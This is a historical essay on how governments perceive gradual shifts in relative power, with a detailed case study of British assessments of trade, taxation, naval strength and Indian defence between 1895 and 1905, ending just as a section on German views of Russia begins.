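# How states perceive gradual shifts in relative power

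## Why slow changes in power are hard to see

Relative power is a state's capabilities compared with those of its rivals. Writers often express it as a share of a total, such as world steel production or the number of soldiers in all the great powers' armies. A power shift is a lasting change in relative power. A lost war or a revolution can cause one within months, but many shifts build up over years from small differences in how fast populations, industries and armies grow, and no single event marks their start.

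Leaders have to judge a slow shift in power while it is still under way. British ministers faced this problem around 1900, German ministers faced it with Russia before 1914, and Soviet leaders faced it in the 1970s and 1980s. Americans have faced it with the Soviet Union, Japan and then China, and the American and Chinese governments now face it with artificial intelligence.

Much of foreign policy depends on estimates of national power. The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in 1943 that a statesman must constantly keep the nation's commitments in balance with its power, with some power to spare, which is impossible without such an estimate. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues in *The Weary Titan*, a study of Britain between 1895 and 1905, that a real shift in power may have no effect on policy until somebody perceives it, because a government that does not know it is losing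 relative power has no reason to look for allies.

No one observes power directly, so leaders watch indicators, which are simple figures that stand for power, such as exports, battleships, national output or benchmark scores. The recognition lag is the time between a power shift, as scholars later date it, and the point when leaders accept it as a fact to act on.

### Growing and declining at once

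A state can grow richer every year and still lose relative power. Britain and Germany before the First World War are an example. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification*, puts the growth of output per person between 1871 and 1913 at 0.81 per cent a year in Britain and 1.48 per cent a year in Germany. Over those 42 years, output per person therefore grew by about 40 per cent in Britain and 85 per cent in Germany. German output per person rose by about 32 per cent relative to British (1.85 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 1.32), or about two thirds of 1 per cent a year.

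An official in London would have seen little sign of the shift in any one of those years. Output per person was still rising in most years. The gap between the two growth rates, two thirds of a percentage point, was smaller than the usual difference between a good year for trade and a bad one, and neither government compiled national accounts that might have revealed it.

The change looks smaller still as a share. The political scientist Charles Doran, in *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*, treats relative power as a ratio, with the state's capability on top and that of the whole system of states underneath. A share rises only if the state outgrows the system. As a rule of thumb:

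yearly change in share ≈ share × (growth of the state − growth of the whole)

Suppose two powers of equal size make up the whole system, and one grows at 2 per cent a year and the other at 3. After twenty years the slower one's share has fallen from 50 per cent to 45 per cent, a quarter of a point a year. The total is a large loss for a great power, but any revision of the statistics could hide a single year's change.

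Doran adds that a rising state's share of power will not go on rising for ever, even if every state keeps growing at a constant rate. Suppose three states have 60, 38 and 2 per cent of the total and grow at 1, 3 and 8 per cent a year. The second state's share climbs at first because it is growing faster than the system as a whole. But as the third state comes to make up more of the system, it raises the average growth rate, which passes 3 per cent after about 38 years. The second state's share then peaks at about 48 per cent and begins to fall, though its own growth rate has not changed. The share stays within half a point of its peak from year 33 to year 43, so even a statistician with perfect figures would struggle to say in year 43 whether it was declining or had only paused.

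Doran concedes the same about another kind of turn, the inflection point, where a state's share of power is still rising but starts to rise more slowly. The change is so slight that neither people at the time nor later historians could date it with confidence. He still holds that leaders suffer a shock, because their expectations about the future reverse. The historical record would have to show whether they do, but if historians cannot date the turn, they cannot say precisely how late anyone noticed it.

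### An index of capability

Scholars who want to date power shifts need one measure that covers many states over a long period. The most widely used is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) from Correlates of War, an academic project that collects data on states and their wars. The current edition of the project's dataset, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022 and contains six figures for each state in each year: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure.

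According to the codebook, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), a state's CINC score for a given year is the average of its shares of the world total in each of the six measures, all weighted equally. An army of 300 thousand in a world with 20,000 thousand soldiers is a share of 0.015. A state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 has a score of 0.031, or about 3 per cent of the world's capabilities. The last share accounts for two fifths of that score; without it the average would be 0.022. A score of 1 would mean that one state had all the people, steel, energy and soldiers in the world. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the manual page of a software package for conflict researchers.

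The compilers define power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence, and they acknowledge that material capabilities are not the same thing. The index omits geography, the quality of political institutions and the competence of those who run them. Three of its six figures count people, so a populous state scores well however poor it is. The six figures are weighted equally, though no finding shows that they matter equally. The compilers also estimated many of the older figures by drawing a line between two known points, which is a problem for people who use the data to find out when a trend changed. A typing error in one edition gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of 1.004 million, and correcting it lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

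CINC can still be a useful measure of power, but a CINC score is not evidence of what any leader believed. J. David Singer and his colleagues assembled the first version in the 1960s, for the major powers only. Later teams rebuilt parts of it, and for one edition they recalculated the entire energy series from raw sources. A British minister in 1900 had no such index and relied on trade returns and lists of warships, but neither exports nor battleships are among CINC's six components. In a footnote, Friedberg criticizes an early study that used CINC to predict which states go to war for not addressing whether statesmen used the index, or how their calculations would lead from a score to a war. A scholar's measure will explain a statesman's actions less well if it differs greatly from the one he had in mind.

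### Counting and picturing

Friedberg found little in the main theories of international relations about how leaders actually assess power. But the theories' assumptions implied two accounts, which he called the calculative and perceptual models.

In the calculative model, leaders think of power as a stock of goods. The government knows the size of its own army, navy, population and economy, compares them with the same statistics for its rivals, and detects any change by updating the figures periodically. Friedberg cites an earlier essay in which Doran describes estimating relative national power as not much different from a firm estimating its market share. Some scholars have tabulated national power. In a 1977 book, Ray Cline added up population and territory, economic capability and military capability, multiplied the sum by a figure for strategy and national will, and gave every country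 a score, from 3 for Cuba to 523 for the Soviet Union.

Structural realism, the school of Kenneth Waltz, implicitly makes the same assumption. It explains the behaviour of states by the distribution of power among them, though Waltz allowed that a state's internal character also affects its response. But a change in the distribution can change behaviour only if someone notices it, and theories of this type generally take that for granted. If they are right, policy should adjust a little every year as power shifts, and any lag in recognising a shift should last no longer than it takes to collect the statistics.

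The perceptual model comes from an older school of realists, who thought measuring power was both indispensable and very difficult. Hans Morgenthau, one of the best known, concluded that it comes down to "a series of hunches". In this view, leaders form images of their own and other countries, partly from past wars, and keep those images after the facts have changed. The English statesman Lord Bolingbroke made the same case two centuries earlier in his *Letters on the Study and Use of History*, where he compared the turning of the scales of power to the solstice. In the days around midsummer, nobody can tell by looking that the sun has begun to go back, and people notice only after it has moved some way in the new direction. The three-state example above behaves the same way at its peak.

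Bolingbroke thought that a declining state overestimates itself, because it keeps the confidence that its former wealth and skill gave it, and that a rising state underestimates itself, because it does not yet feel its strength. Other states, even those with most reason to watch, misjudge both. They "continue to dread a power no longer able to hurt them", or feel no alarm at one that grows every day. His example of a declining state was Spain, "proud and poor, and enterprising and feeble", which still thought itself a match for France in the years before it had to make peace in 1659. His example of a rising state was France, which a few years later let an alliance of three states check its armies, although much larger coalitions afterwards failed to do so.

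If images govern assessment, policy should stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly, a pattern Friedberg likens to a step-function. The writers he draws on disagree about what causes the change. Robert Jervis, who studied perception in international politics, thought that sudden events change images more than slow developments do. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied crises, found that leaders' deeper images of an opponent hardly change even in a crisis, and that change usually comes with new people in office. Karl Deutsch and Richard Merritt, working on public opinion, thought that the full effect of events often has to wait for a new generation. Depending on which account is right, a government might correct its beliefs within a week of a defeat, or it could stay wrong for twenty years or more until a generation retires.

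The two models also predict different patterns of error, so the historical record can help tell them apart. Leaders who rely on figures will overestimate a rival as easily as they underestimate it when the data are bad, but new figures will soon correct them. If leaders instead keep an existing belief about relative power, their estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and by more each year, until something makes them abandon that belief. Friedberg's finding for Britain fits neither model neatly, because official estimates changed sooner for some kinds of power than for others.

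Doran objects to separating perception from numbers. Britain and Germany around 1908 could not have planned their navies without some idea of how many dreadnoughts, the new big-gun battleships, the other side had. But numbers mean little until someone has judged what a rival will do with its ships. Doran therefore proposes a single process of estimation in which leaders use both numbers and perception to work out the long-term trend. This is a convincing account of how sensible people think, but it leaves open the more important question of how long leaders can hold a view that the figures contradict.

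### Measuring a recognition lag

Historians usually measure the lag in leaders' perception of a shift in power by comparing two dates. They use the best later estimate of the balance between two states to date the shift, then read cabinet papers, budgets, intelligence estimates and speeches from the time to find when leaders accepted it and began to reason from it. The lag is the difference between the two dates. Comparing leaders' views with the later estimate also shows how much they overestimated or underestimated their state's relative power at a given moment.

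A state's failure to counter a shift in power does not prove that its leaders missed the shift. Oliver Cromwell joined France against Spain in the 1650s, when the balance had already turned in France's favour. Bolingbroke writes that Cromwell either failed to see the turn or saw it and acted against the general interest of Europe for reasons of his own. The alliance alone does not show which. Charles I, whom Bolingbroke thought no great politician, seems to have noticed the turn years before. To find out what officials believed, Friedberg studies arguments over practical policy, in which they had to state their assumptions to one another. This works well for governments that argued on paper and later opened their archives, but much less well for others.

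The method's first weakness is hindsight, and Friedberg admits that he judges his subjects against a future they could not see. The historian knows that the trend continued, but people at the time knew only that it had run for some years and might stop. A minister who declined to extrapolate from five years of figures was not necessarily being obtuse. Hindsight also affects which cases get studied. Anyone who starts from a known decline and looks for when leaders recognized it will nearly always find that they recognized it late. This approach leaves out alarms over declines that never happened, though the leaders who raised them misjudged power just as badly. Friedberg names such cases as worth examining alongside his own.

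The other, deeper weakness is that there is no agreed measure of power for beliefs to lag behind. Germany's rise relative to Britain before the First World War is among the most closely studied shifts in power, but in the modern estimates that Crafts collects, the date when Germany overtook Britain depends on the measure. By 1913 Germany made 14.8 per cent of the world's manufactures and Britain 13.6 per cent. Britain still led in exports of manufactures, with 30.2 per cent of the world total against Germany's 26.6. Germany's output per person had risen from 56 per cent of the British level in 1871 to only 74 per cent in 1913.

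Specialists disagree even about a single measure, such as output per worker. Crafts puts German industry as a whole ahead of British industry on this measure by 1901. The economic historians Broadberry and Burhop find that the two countries had broadly similar levels in manufacturing alone from 1871 to 1938. By 1907 Germany had a large lead in heavy industry, but Britain had an equally large lead in light industry that offset it. They describe the question as a continuing controversy.

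A British minister who said in 1910 that Germany had not caught up was therefore wrong on one measure and right on the other two. But Germany was gaining on all three of Crafts's measures, so a minister who denied that was wrong whichever figures he preferred. Historians can usually be more certain about which state was gaining than about when it overtook the other. Leaders can also make two different kinds of error. A leader may misread an indicator, and later estimates of the same quantity will show by how much. Or he may read it correctly when it is a poor guide to power. Showing that he was wrong then depends on an argument about what power consists of, and historians are no more certain about that than he was.

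## Britain, 1895 to 1905: trade figures, tax limits and battleship counts

The Conservatives governed Britain from the summer of 1895 to the end of 1905, first under Lord Salisbury and from 1902 under his nephew Arthur Balfour. For much of that time ministers argued about whether Britain was still as strong as it had been, and cabinet papers and parliamentary debates record the argument at length. From October 1899 to May 1902 Britain also fought the Boer War in South Africa, which took far more men and money than ministers had expected. In 1902 Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, described Britain to the premiers of the self-governing colonies as a weary Titan staggering under the weight of its fate. The image, from a poem by Matthew Arnold, also gave Friedberg's book its title.

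Friedberg divides national power into four kinds, as ministers of the time did. Economic power was Britain's position in the international economy, and financial power was its capacity to pay for an adequate defence. Sea power was control of the seas, and military power was the ability to defend the empire's land borders. Different officials tracked each kind, using different figures. In Friedberg's judgement, British leaders did too little about industry and refused to think seriously about a large land war, but were much too pessimistic about how much money the country could raise.

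### Exports and the tariff campaign

Britain's share of world manufacturing had been falling for a generation. The economic historian Paul Bairoch later estimated it at 22.9 per cent in 1880 and 18.5 per cent in 1900, while the American share rose from 14.7 to 23.6 per cent. Britain was losing about a fifth of a percentage point a year, and the United States overtook it during those twenty years. Ministers could not have known either fact at the time, because Bairoch published his estimates in 1982 and the British government did not take a census of industrial production until 1907.

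Ministers had monthly trade returns to work from. Customs officers recorded the goods that passed through the ports, and the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, published the totals. Export values were therefore the most convenient sign of how industry was doing, and politicians on all sides used them.

People in Britain could notice foreign competition without a census. In his popular 1896 book *Made in Germany*, the journalist E. E. Williams complained of German goods in every British household. The historian Paul Kennedy, who reviewed Friedberg's book for The New York Review of Books in 1989, describes many commissions on lost markets, technical education and public health. A movement for "national efficiency" wanted much more thorough reform than the piecemeal measures that followed.

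In May 1903 Chamberlain called for an end to free trade, Britain's policy since the 1840s. He resigned from the cabinet in September to campaign for duties on foreign goods, with better terms for the colonies. At Glasgow in October he proposed duties of two shillings a quarter on foreign corn, 5 per cent on foreign meat and dairy produce, and an average of 10 per cent on foreign manufactures. He relied heavily on the export figures. Britain had exported about £256 million of its own goods in 1872 and about £278 million in 1902, a rise of less than 9 per cent, and Chamberlain called the trade practically stagnant.

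Free traders replied that he had picked a misleading year to start from. Trade was booming in 1872, and export prices had since fallen by about a third. A 9 per cent rise in total value therefore implied that the quantity of goods sold had grown by more than 60 per cent (1.09 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.63). The two sides also disagreed about imports. In 1902 Britain bought about £180 million more in goods from abroad than it sold. Tariff reformers took this as a sign that the country was living on its capital. Free traders pointed to earnings from shipping, insurance and foreign investment, which the customs figures left out and which more than covered the gap.

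Chamberlain was right that Britain was losing ground, but the stagnation he found in the export figures was mostly an effect of falling prices. The free traders were right about this, but a growing quantity of exports did not mean that Britain was keeping up. Exports were an especially poor measure of American industry, because manufacturers in the United States sold most of their goods at home. In 1913 Britain still exported more manufactures than Germany, as the figures collected by Crafts show, and more than the United States. But by then, Bairoch estimates, American factories were making more than twice as much as British ones.

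Chamberlain's campaign split his party. Balfour sought a compromise in which Britain would threaten tariffs only to make other countries lower theirs, and he lost ministers from both wings of his cabinet. The Liberals defended free trade at the election of January 1906 and won by a landslide.

Friedberg asks why Britain's leaders were "unable or unwilling" to do anything about economic decline. Kennedy attributes this to a widespread and understandable resistance to change. Most people were comfortable, and if every country was getting richer, it did not seem to matter much that the German and American economies were growing twice as fast. The political scientist Timothy McKeown offers a more technical reason in *The foreign policy of a declining power* (1991), a review essay that covers Friedberg's book. He points to the theory of "cycling" in coalitions. A majority may want some tariff,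 but any particular tariff leaves somebody out, and the losers can break up the majority by offering some of its members a better bargain. A government with few ways of compensating losers will struggle to hold such a majority together. McKeown cites some evidence that people in the tariff dispute saw their difficulty this way.

Both explanations concern the failure to act, and both could hold even if the government knew it faced stronger competitors. But poor statistics made inaction easier, because a minister who preferred to leave things alone could always find a series of trade returns that was rising.

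### The limits of taxation

Defence had become more expensive well before the Boer War. The table shows annual spending in millions of pounds, for financial years ending on 31 March. The figures come from an appendix to *Imperialism, A Study* by the economist J. A. Hobson, a critic of the empire.

| Year | Army | Navy | Extra cost of war | All government spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1895 | 17.9 | 17.5 | – | 93.9 |
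| 1897 | 18.3 | 22.2 | – | 101.5 |
| 1899 | 20.0 | 24.1 | – | 108.2 |
| 1900 | 20.6 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 133.7 |
| 1901 | 24.5 | 29.5 | 67.2 | 183.6 |

Between 1895 and 1899, spending on the navy rose by 37 per cent and total spending by 15 per cent. In the next two years the total rose by a further 70 per cent, mostly because of the Boer War. Even without the war charges, the cost of the army and navy rose by almost £10 million, and ministers could not expect that increase to disappear when peace came.

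Sir Michael Hicks Beach, Chancellor of the Exchequer until 1902, borrowed heavily and raised taxes. The income tax rose from eightpence in the pound (3.3 per cent) before the war to one shilling and threepence (6.25 per cent) by 1902, and he also put duties on sugar and imported corn. He warned his colleagues in 1901 that spending could not keep growing as it had. In 1904 a later Chancellor, Joseph Chamberlain's son Austen, told the cabinet that the country did not have enough money to do everything it would like for imperial defence.

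The Treasury based this belief on a few familiar figures, chiefly the rate of income tax and the price of Consols, the government's main long-term bonds. Chancellors traditionally kept income tax low in peacetime so that they could raise it in an emergency such as war, so a rate above a shilling after the war looked like a reserve already spent. Consols had sold for more than £110 in the late 1890s and fetched about £90 in 1903, which looked like a loss of confidence in the government's credit. But an old agreement also cut the interest on Consols from 2.75 to 2.5 per cent in April 1903, which would have lowered their price even if confidence had not changed.

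The Treasury could not tell from either figure how much the country could pay if it had to. Kennedy notes that the government's share of national output was under 10 per cent, and that outside the Boer War years the government ran a surplus and steadily paid off its debt. He reports Friedberg's view that political leaders, with rare exceptions, were decidedly unimaginative about new taxes. Friedberg writes that it was simply incorrect to conclude that Britain had reached the limit of its resources.

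Later events bear him out. In the People's Budget of 1909 the Liberals raised the income tax and added a super-tax on the largest incomes, and by 1914 the navy alone cost nearly £50 million a year. By the end of the First World War the standard rate of income tax was six shillings in the pound, or 30 per cent. The state could collect such sums partly because it had kept the income tax, which Parliament had brought back in 1842 as a temporary measure and which opponents repeatedly tried to abolish. In *Investing in fiscal capacity*, Goenaga and Sabaté (2026) used computer analysis of parliamentary debates from 1803 to 1913 to study how military worries affected arguments about tax. From the 1840s to the 1880s the tax's supporters invoked the needs of defence, and they won each time. Goenaga and Sabaté also find that MPs quarrelled less about taxation when military matters came up in the debate,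 so a foreign threat was one of the things that could shift the limit on taxes.

The Chancellors had a partial defence. The House of Lords rejected the 1909 budget, causing a constitutional crisis that took two general elections and an Act of Parliament to settle. A Conservative minister in 1902 could hardly have proposed the same taxes to his own party. He might fairly have said that the government could not raise much more without a political fight it did not want. The Treasury instead made a false claim about national power, telling the cabinet that the money was not there.

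The Admiralty accepted the Treasury's view of what Britain could afford and planned its ships accordingly. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, Lord Selborne, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy), planned in 1904 to build five battleships and eight armoured cruisers over two years. He treated those numbers as maximums and wanted fewer, for the sake of "national finance and credit". The next year's naval estimates were about £3.5 million lower.

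### The two-power standard

In 1889 Lord George Hamilton, a predecessor of Selborne's, told Parliament that the fleet should be at least as strong as those of any two other countries combined. This became the two-power standard. Most people took the two powers to be France and Russia, which formed an alliance in the early 1890s.

In practice the standard was a count of battleships. Hansard (1904), the record of debates in Parliament, reports that in March of that year the MP Robert Yerburgh asked the Admiralty to confirm how many battleships each country had laid down since the start of 1889. Its spokesman agreed that the numbers were correct: 50 for Britain, including two recently bought from Chile, 22 for France, 26 for Russia and 27 for Germany. He added that the standard counted only battleships. Britain therefore met it against France and Russia (48 together) or France and Germany (49),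 but not against Russia and Germany (53).

| Rivals | Their battleships | Britain's 50 compared |
|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 48 | 2 more |
| France and Germany | 49 | 1 more |
| Russia and Germany | 53 | 3 fewer |

Britain was just ahead of the two countries Hamilton had in mind when he devised the standard, but behind the two that had built the most. Yerburgh pointed out that the next programmes would add two battleships for Britain, two for Germany and four for Russia. Once all eight were under construction, Britain would have 52 battleships against 59 for Germany and Russia together.

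These figures overstate the threat to Britain. Germany laid down only twenty full-sized battleships in those years, and the figure of 27 evidently includes seven coast-defence ships of about 4,000 tons. Most British battleships of the period displaced 13,000 tons or more. Counting only full-sized ships, Russia and Germany together had at most 46. Japan had attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur a month before Yerburgh asked his question, and by June 1905 it had sunk or captured most of the Russian battleships. Britain's margin over any two powers therefore grew enormously in fifteen months without any action by the Admiralty.

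Battleship counts also left out where the ships were stationed. A navy could equal the next two largest combined and still be outnumbered in the Caribbean or off the coast of China, because most of its ships had to stay near Europe to watch the other two. The United States and Japan were building fleets that could dominate their own waters, but neither was yet one of the two largest naval powers after Britain, so their growth hardly affected the two-power standard. Britain could therefore meet the standard every year while losing control of distant oceans.

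Selborne wrote in 1901 that the Americans, if they chose to pay for it, could build a navy as large as Britain's and then a larger one. He planned British naval construction without counting them as an enemy. That same year, Britain agreed by treaty that the United States could build and control a canal across Central America, and in January 1902 it formed an alliance with Japan. In 1904 and 1905 the Admiralty broke up or reduced its squadrons in American waters and then brought the battleships home from China. Friedberg titles his chapter on these decisions "The Surrender of Worldwide Supremacy" and wonders why ministers took such a grave step with so little anguish.

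The two-power standard probably explains much of this. Ministers could truthfully tell Parliament that the navy was still a match for any two others, and an MP who counted battleships would find this true, or nearly so. Withdrawing a squadron from Halifax or Hong Kong did not lower any accepted measure of naval strength.

Ministers altered the formula when it became inconvenient. In March 1905, Selborne told the House of Lords that France had once been the only other great naval power, but that Russia, Japan and Germany were now competing too (The Spectator, 1905). He said the Admiralty had to be free from "any bondage of form" and ready to build more as its rivals did, though he thought a three-power standard needless, if not impossible. He also said the rule had never applied to cruisers, which protected trade in distant seas.

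The Liberals had even more trouble with the definition. In *Naval Defence Two-Power Standard*, Hansard's record of a 1909 debate, a Conservative MP goes through the government's statements one by one. Early in 1908 H. H. Asquith, soon to be Prime Minister, said that the navy must command the sea against any "reasonably possible combination of Powers". Members of his party who wanted a smaller fleet took this to exclude the United States, an improbable enemy, and Japan, an ally. In November Asquith agreed to a much stricter version, which required 10 per cent more capital ships (the largest warships) than the next two strongest powers combined, wherever they might be. On Yerburgh's figures, that rule would have required 59 battleships in 1904 instead of 50. At Easter 1909 Winston Churchill, the President of the Board of Trade, wrote in a published letter that the standard had no meaning at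 present, because no two naval powers were likely to combine against Britain, and that building against the United States would be absurd.

By 1911, according to Hansard (1911), the First Lord would answer only for Asquith's 1909 definition of the two-power standard, not the 1908 one. A year later the government announced that it would build 60 per cent more of the newest battleships than Germany, and stopped measuring the navy against a second power.

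The historian Andreas Rose, in *Between Empire and Continent*, a study of British policy before 1914, calls the two-power standard over-rated and describes it as a way to placate Parliament. He argues that the Admiralty was really aiming for supremacy over all modern fleets through better and more mobile ships. The history of the standard's definition gives him some support, because Selborne and Churchill first decided which countries Britain might have to fight and then chose which navies to count. If the standard was mostly a tool for getting money out of Parliament, it is weak evidence of how admirals saw the balance of power, but it still determined what MPs and newspaper readers could see of that balance.

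### Railways and the defence of India

The navy could do little about an attack on India by land. Russia had conquered most of Central Asia between the 1860s and the 1880s, and its territory now reached the northern border of Afghanistan. Balfour said in a speech at Glasgow in January 1905, according to the press cable *British Defences*, that this was the only place where Britain might come into conflict with a great military empire. The army's problem was how to defend Afghanistan.

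Planners in London and India tried to work out how large a force Russia could put into Afghanistan and how many men Britain would have to send to stop it. The enormous size of the Russian army mattered less to them than the number of soldiers it could feed there. Beyond the last railway station, pack animals had to carry everything, and the animals also had to be fed, so each day's march reduced the supplies that reached the front. A railway greatly increased the number of soldiers Russia could supply. One line from the Caspian Sea already had a branch to Kushk, on the Afghan frontier, and another, from Orenburg to Tashkent, would soon connect Central Asia with European Russia. An invader would still have to cover more than 400 miles from Kushk to reach the British railhead near Kandahar.

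The Committee of Imperial Defence, which Balfour's government had set up in 1902 to bring ministers, admirals and generals together, spent much of its early life on this question. Balfour explained its conclusions to the House of Commons on 11 May 1905, in a speech he later published as the pamphlet *Imperial Defence* (1905). According to a cable to New Zealand, also headed *Imperial Defence*, he argued that an invasion of India was possible, but that Russia could not take the country in a sudden attack while Afghanistan lay in between, because the main problem was transport and supply. The Ashburton Guardian's *Russian Activity in Asia* (1905) concluded that Russia could not hope to strike a serious blow at India unless it was allowed to build strategic railways in Afghanistan. Balfour said that Britain should treat any attempt to build them as an act of aggression.

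Hansard (1905) records the committee's estimate that Britain would need eight divisions, or 80,000 men, in the first year of a war on the Indian frontier. One MP asked where these men would come from if the opposition got the smaller army it wanted. The question was reasonable, because Britain had no conscription and had needed nearly 450,000 soldiers from all parts of the empire to defeat two small Boer republics.

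The Secretary for War had recently told the Commons that preparing for an invasion of Britain itself would require conscription. Balfour's speech also addressed this concern, using figures to argue that a power like France could not successfully invade England even if the fleet were away from home waters. Because the government needed no mass army at home and only 80,000 men for the first year in India, it could keep its volunteer army. Lord Roberts, who had commanded in South Africa, disagreed and campaigned unsuccessfully for compulsory service over the following years.

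Ministers responded to the danger to India with diplomacy instead. In August 1905 they renewed the alliance with Japan and extended it to cover India, and in 1907 the Liberals reached an agreement with Russia over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. These agreements protected India at very little cost.

Friedberg criticizes British leaders for refusing, despite clear warnings, to think realistically about large-scale land warfare. The estimate of 80,000 men was careful, but it covered only one frontier and only the first year. Kennedy extends the criticism to Europe. The government moved its battle fleets to the North Sea to meet the German threat, but never properly faced what it would take to stop Germany from dominating the Continent in an age of mass, industrialized war. Britain sent a small professional army to France in 1914 and had to introduce conscription in 1916.

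### Four debates instead of one

Friedberg attributes this to the way the government was organized. No department or minister in Britain assessed national power as a whole. The Board of Trade and the Treasury followed trade and public finances, the Admiralty counted ships, and the War Office and the government of India counted soldiers. Each debated its own kind of power separately, using a simple indicator that outsiders could follow. These indicators made the debates manageable, but officials came to confuse them with the power they were meant to measure.

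New opinions came from what Friedberg calls change agents, middle- and upper-ranking officials whose views had begun to differ from their colleagues'. They changed their minds gradually, as evidence came in. For years they got little attention, and they reached a wider audience only during intense crises such as the Boer War. The war drained the Treasury and embarrassed the army, which made ministers willing to listen to officials who had long been worried, even though it did not change Britain's share of world industry or the number of French and Russian battleships.

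British views changed at different times on different issues. This fits neither the calculative model, which predicts a small change every year, nor the perceptual model, which predicts a change all at once. The Admiralty gave up competing with the United States around 1901. The Treasury wrongly decided between 1901 and 1904 that Britain had run out of money. The new defence committee worked on India from 1903 to 1905 and reached a limited conclusion, and the dispute over industry ended in 1906 with a vote for the existing policy. Friedberg describes changes of this kind as disjointed and uneven. He adds that a government may recognize a decline and still lack the political strength to act on it, as Balfour's did over tariffs.

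The division among departments also left nobody responsible for connecting the issues they handled. More battleships required more revenue, and in the long run more revenue required a growing economy. Chamberlain and some of his allies on the right made that connection, and so did Roberts, who came to think that social reform in the cities had to come before any thorough system of national defence. The government as a whole did not, so it based naval policy on the Treasury's mistaken limit as if that limit were a fact.

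David Morgan-Owen's more recent book, *The Fear of Invasion*, describes the same fragmentation in war planning. *Crouching Lion, Weary Titan* (Bew 2018), a review of the book, reports that senior ministers and military professionals could discuss army and navy strategy together in detail only in the Committee of Imperial Defence. Even there they took decisions case by case, with no coherent direction from the top. But the politicians in Morgan-Owen's book made a different mistake from the ones in Friedberg's. They worried so much about an attack on the British Isles that they tied down the fleet to prevent it and gave up much of its offensive value.

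The role of crisis is the hardest part of Friedberg's explanation to check, because the Boer War coincided with a change of ministers. Selborne went to the Admiralty and Lord Lansdowne to the Foreign Office in November 1900, and Salisbury retired in 1902. Snyder and Diesing, who thought that governments change their deeper beliefs mainly by changing their personnel, could cite those years as evidence for this view. The war may have led the government to adopt the new ministers' opinions, or they might have acted on them without it. One country in one decade is too little evidence to decide, and Friedberg says that other cases will have to show how far his explanation applies elsewhere.

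### Was Britain a weary titan?

Some historians reject the decline that Friedberg set out to explain. Neilson (1991), in *Greatly Exaggerated*, calls the decline of Britain before 1914 a myth. He argues that Britain was still the greatest power and the only one with a truly worldwide reach, and that its share of industrial output is a poor measure of that position. According to Rose, Neilson objects in *Britain and the Last Tsar*, his later book on British relations with Russia, that historians have read the period backwards from the war with Germany and neglected the Russian threat to India. From London's perspective in 1904, the agreements with France and later Russia were a way of securing the empire by turning Britain's most dangerous rivals into friends, which is not obviously a sign of failure.

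Rose admires this work but thinks Neilson overstates his case. British hostility to Germany was growing in the same years, and people who worried about either Germany or Russia often worried about both. Rose also thinks Neilson makes a mistake similar to the one he criticizes, because he starts from the 1907 agreement with Russia and traces a continuous policy back from it.

Naval historians have made a related case against the idea that Britain gave up its global role. Epstein (2015) argues that the usual account of British strategy rests to a surprising degree on Arthur Marder, an American whose books on the Royal Navy came out from 1940 onwards. In a later essay, *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry*, she says that Marder had only four weeks in the Admiralty's record office in 1938 and could not see everything he wanted. Two later historians, Jon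 Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, worked through far more of the records and found that the Admiralty remained committed to global reach, and that it regarded France and Russia as equal or greater threats than Germany for longer than Marder thought. It also expected to use Britain's hold over the machinery of world trade as a weapon, and industrial decline had not weakened that hold.

Friedberg could easily answer part of this. Neilson is discussing Britain's rank, while Friedberg is discussing how its relative power was changing. A country can be the strongest in the world and still be declining relative to others, and the figures leave little doubt that British industry was. Friedberg could add that he accuses the government of more than complacency, since his chapter on finance describes ministers who thought Britain weaker than it was, much as Neilson believes historians do.

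The disagreement over sea power is harder to resolve because it depends on what counts as supremacy. Friedberg looks at squadrons, which the Admiralty did withdraw from the Americas and the Far East. Sumida and Lambert focus on what the navy could still do, since a fast fleet with coal, bases and telegraph cables around the world could return to a distant ocean if needed. That was enough against a minor power, but their argument is much less convincing for the western Atlantic, where Britain had decided by about 1901 that it would not fight the United States at all. If Neilson and the naval historians are nevertheless right about the rest, the British case is less about leaders noticing decline too late than about leaders partly convincing themselves that it was happening.

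McKeown accepts more of the history but disputes Friedberg's suggestion that the British were slow to recognize their relative decline. He argues that case studies can hardly show that anyone changed his mind more slowly, or more quickly, than a perfectly rational person would have on the same evidence. He also doubts the research behind the idea that beliefs about other countries hardly change. Deutsch and Merritt did not regard their own findings as definitive, and Snyder and Diesing's findings about a crisis of a few weeks do not rule out larger changes over a decade.

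McKeown also objects that Friedberg sometimes treats the two-power standard as an elastic rule that ministers stretched to suit their needs, but draws no general conclusion from this. If the rule followed the policy, as it seems to have done after 1901, it cannot also be the reason the policy was mistaken. Friedberg's best reply is that people used the rule differently. It could mislead a backbench MP who compared 50 battleships with 48, but not Selborne, because he had made the decisions himself.

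Even if both criticisms are right, the Treasury was wrong about how much the country could afford. Hicks Beach and Austen Chamberlain made their claim when the income tax was at or near 6 per cent, and within fifteen years the rate was 30 per cent. This error does not depend on how fast a reasonable Chancellor should have changed his mind, or on whether Britain was declining.

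## Germany and the rise of Russia before 1914

Germany lay between Russia and France, which were allies, and its generals expected to fight both at once. German leaders therefore had to judge Russia's power, which seemed to collapse and then recover within ten years. In 1904 and 1905 Russia lost a war to Japan on land and at sea, and a revolution at home forced the Tsar to grant a parliament. By 1914 it had the largest peacetime army in Europe and about 170 million people to Germany's 67 million.

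William Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987) compares what European statesmen and soldiers thought of Russia's power with the figures political scientists use to measure it in the same years. More than twenty years of statistical work had failed to settle whether war is more likely when power is evenly or unevenly distributed. Like Friedberg, Wohlforth held that power affects policy only through perception, so he suspected that the statistics measured the wrong thing. He drew his evidence from published diplomatic documents and from historians, especially Risto Ropponen, who had collected opinions of Russian strength from the archives.

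### What German leaders thought of Russia

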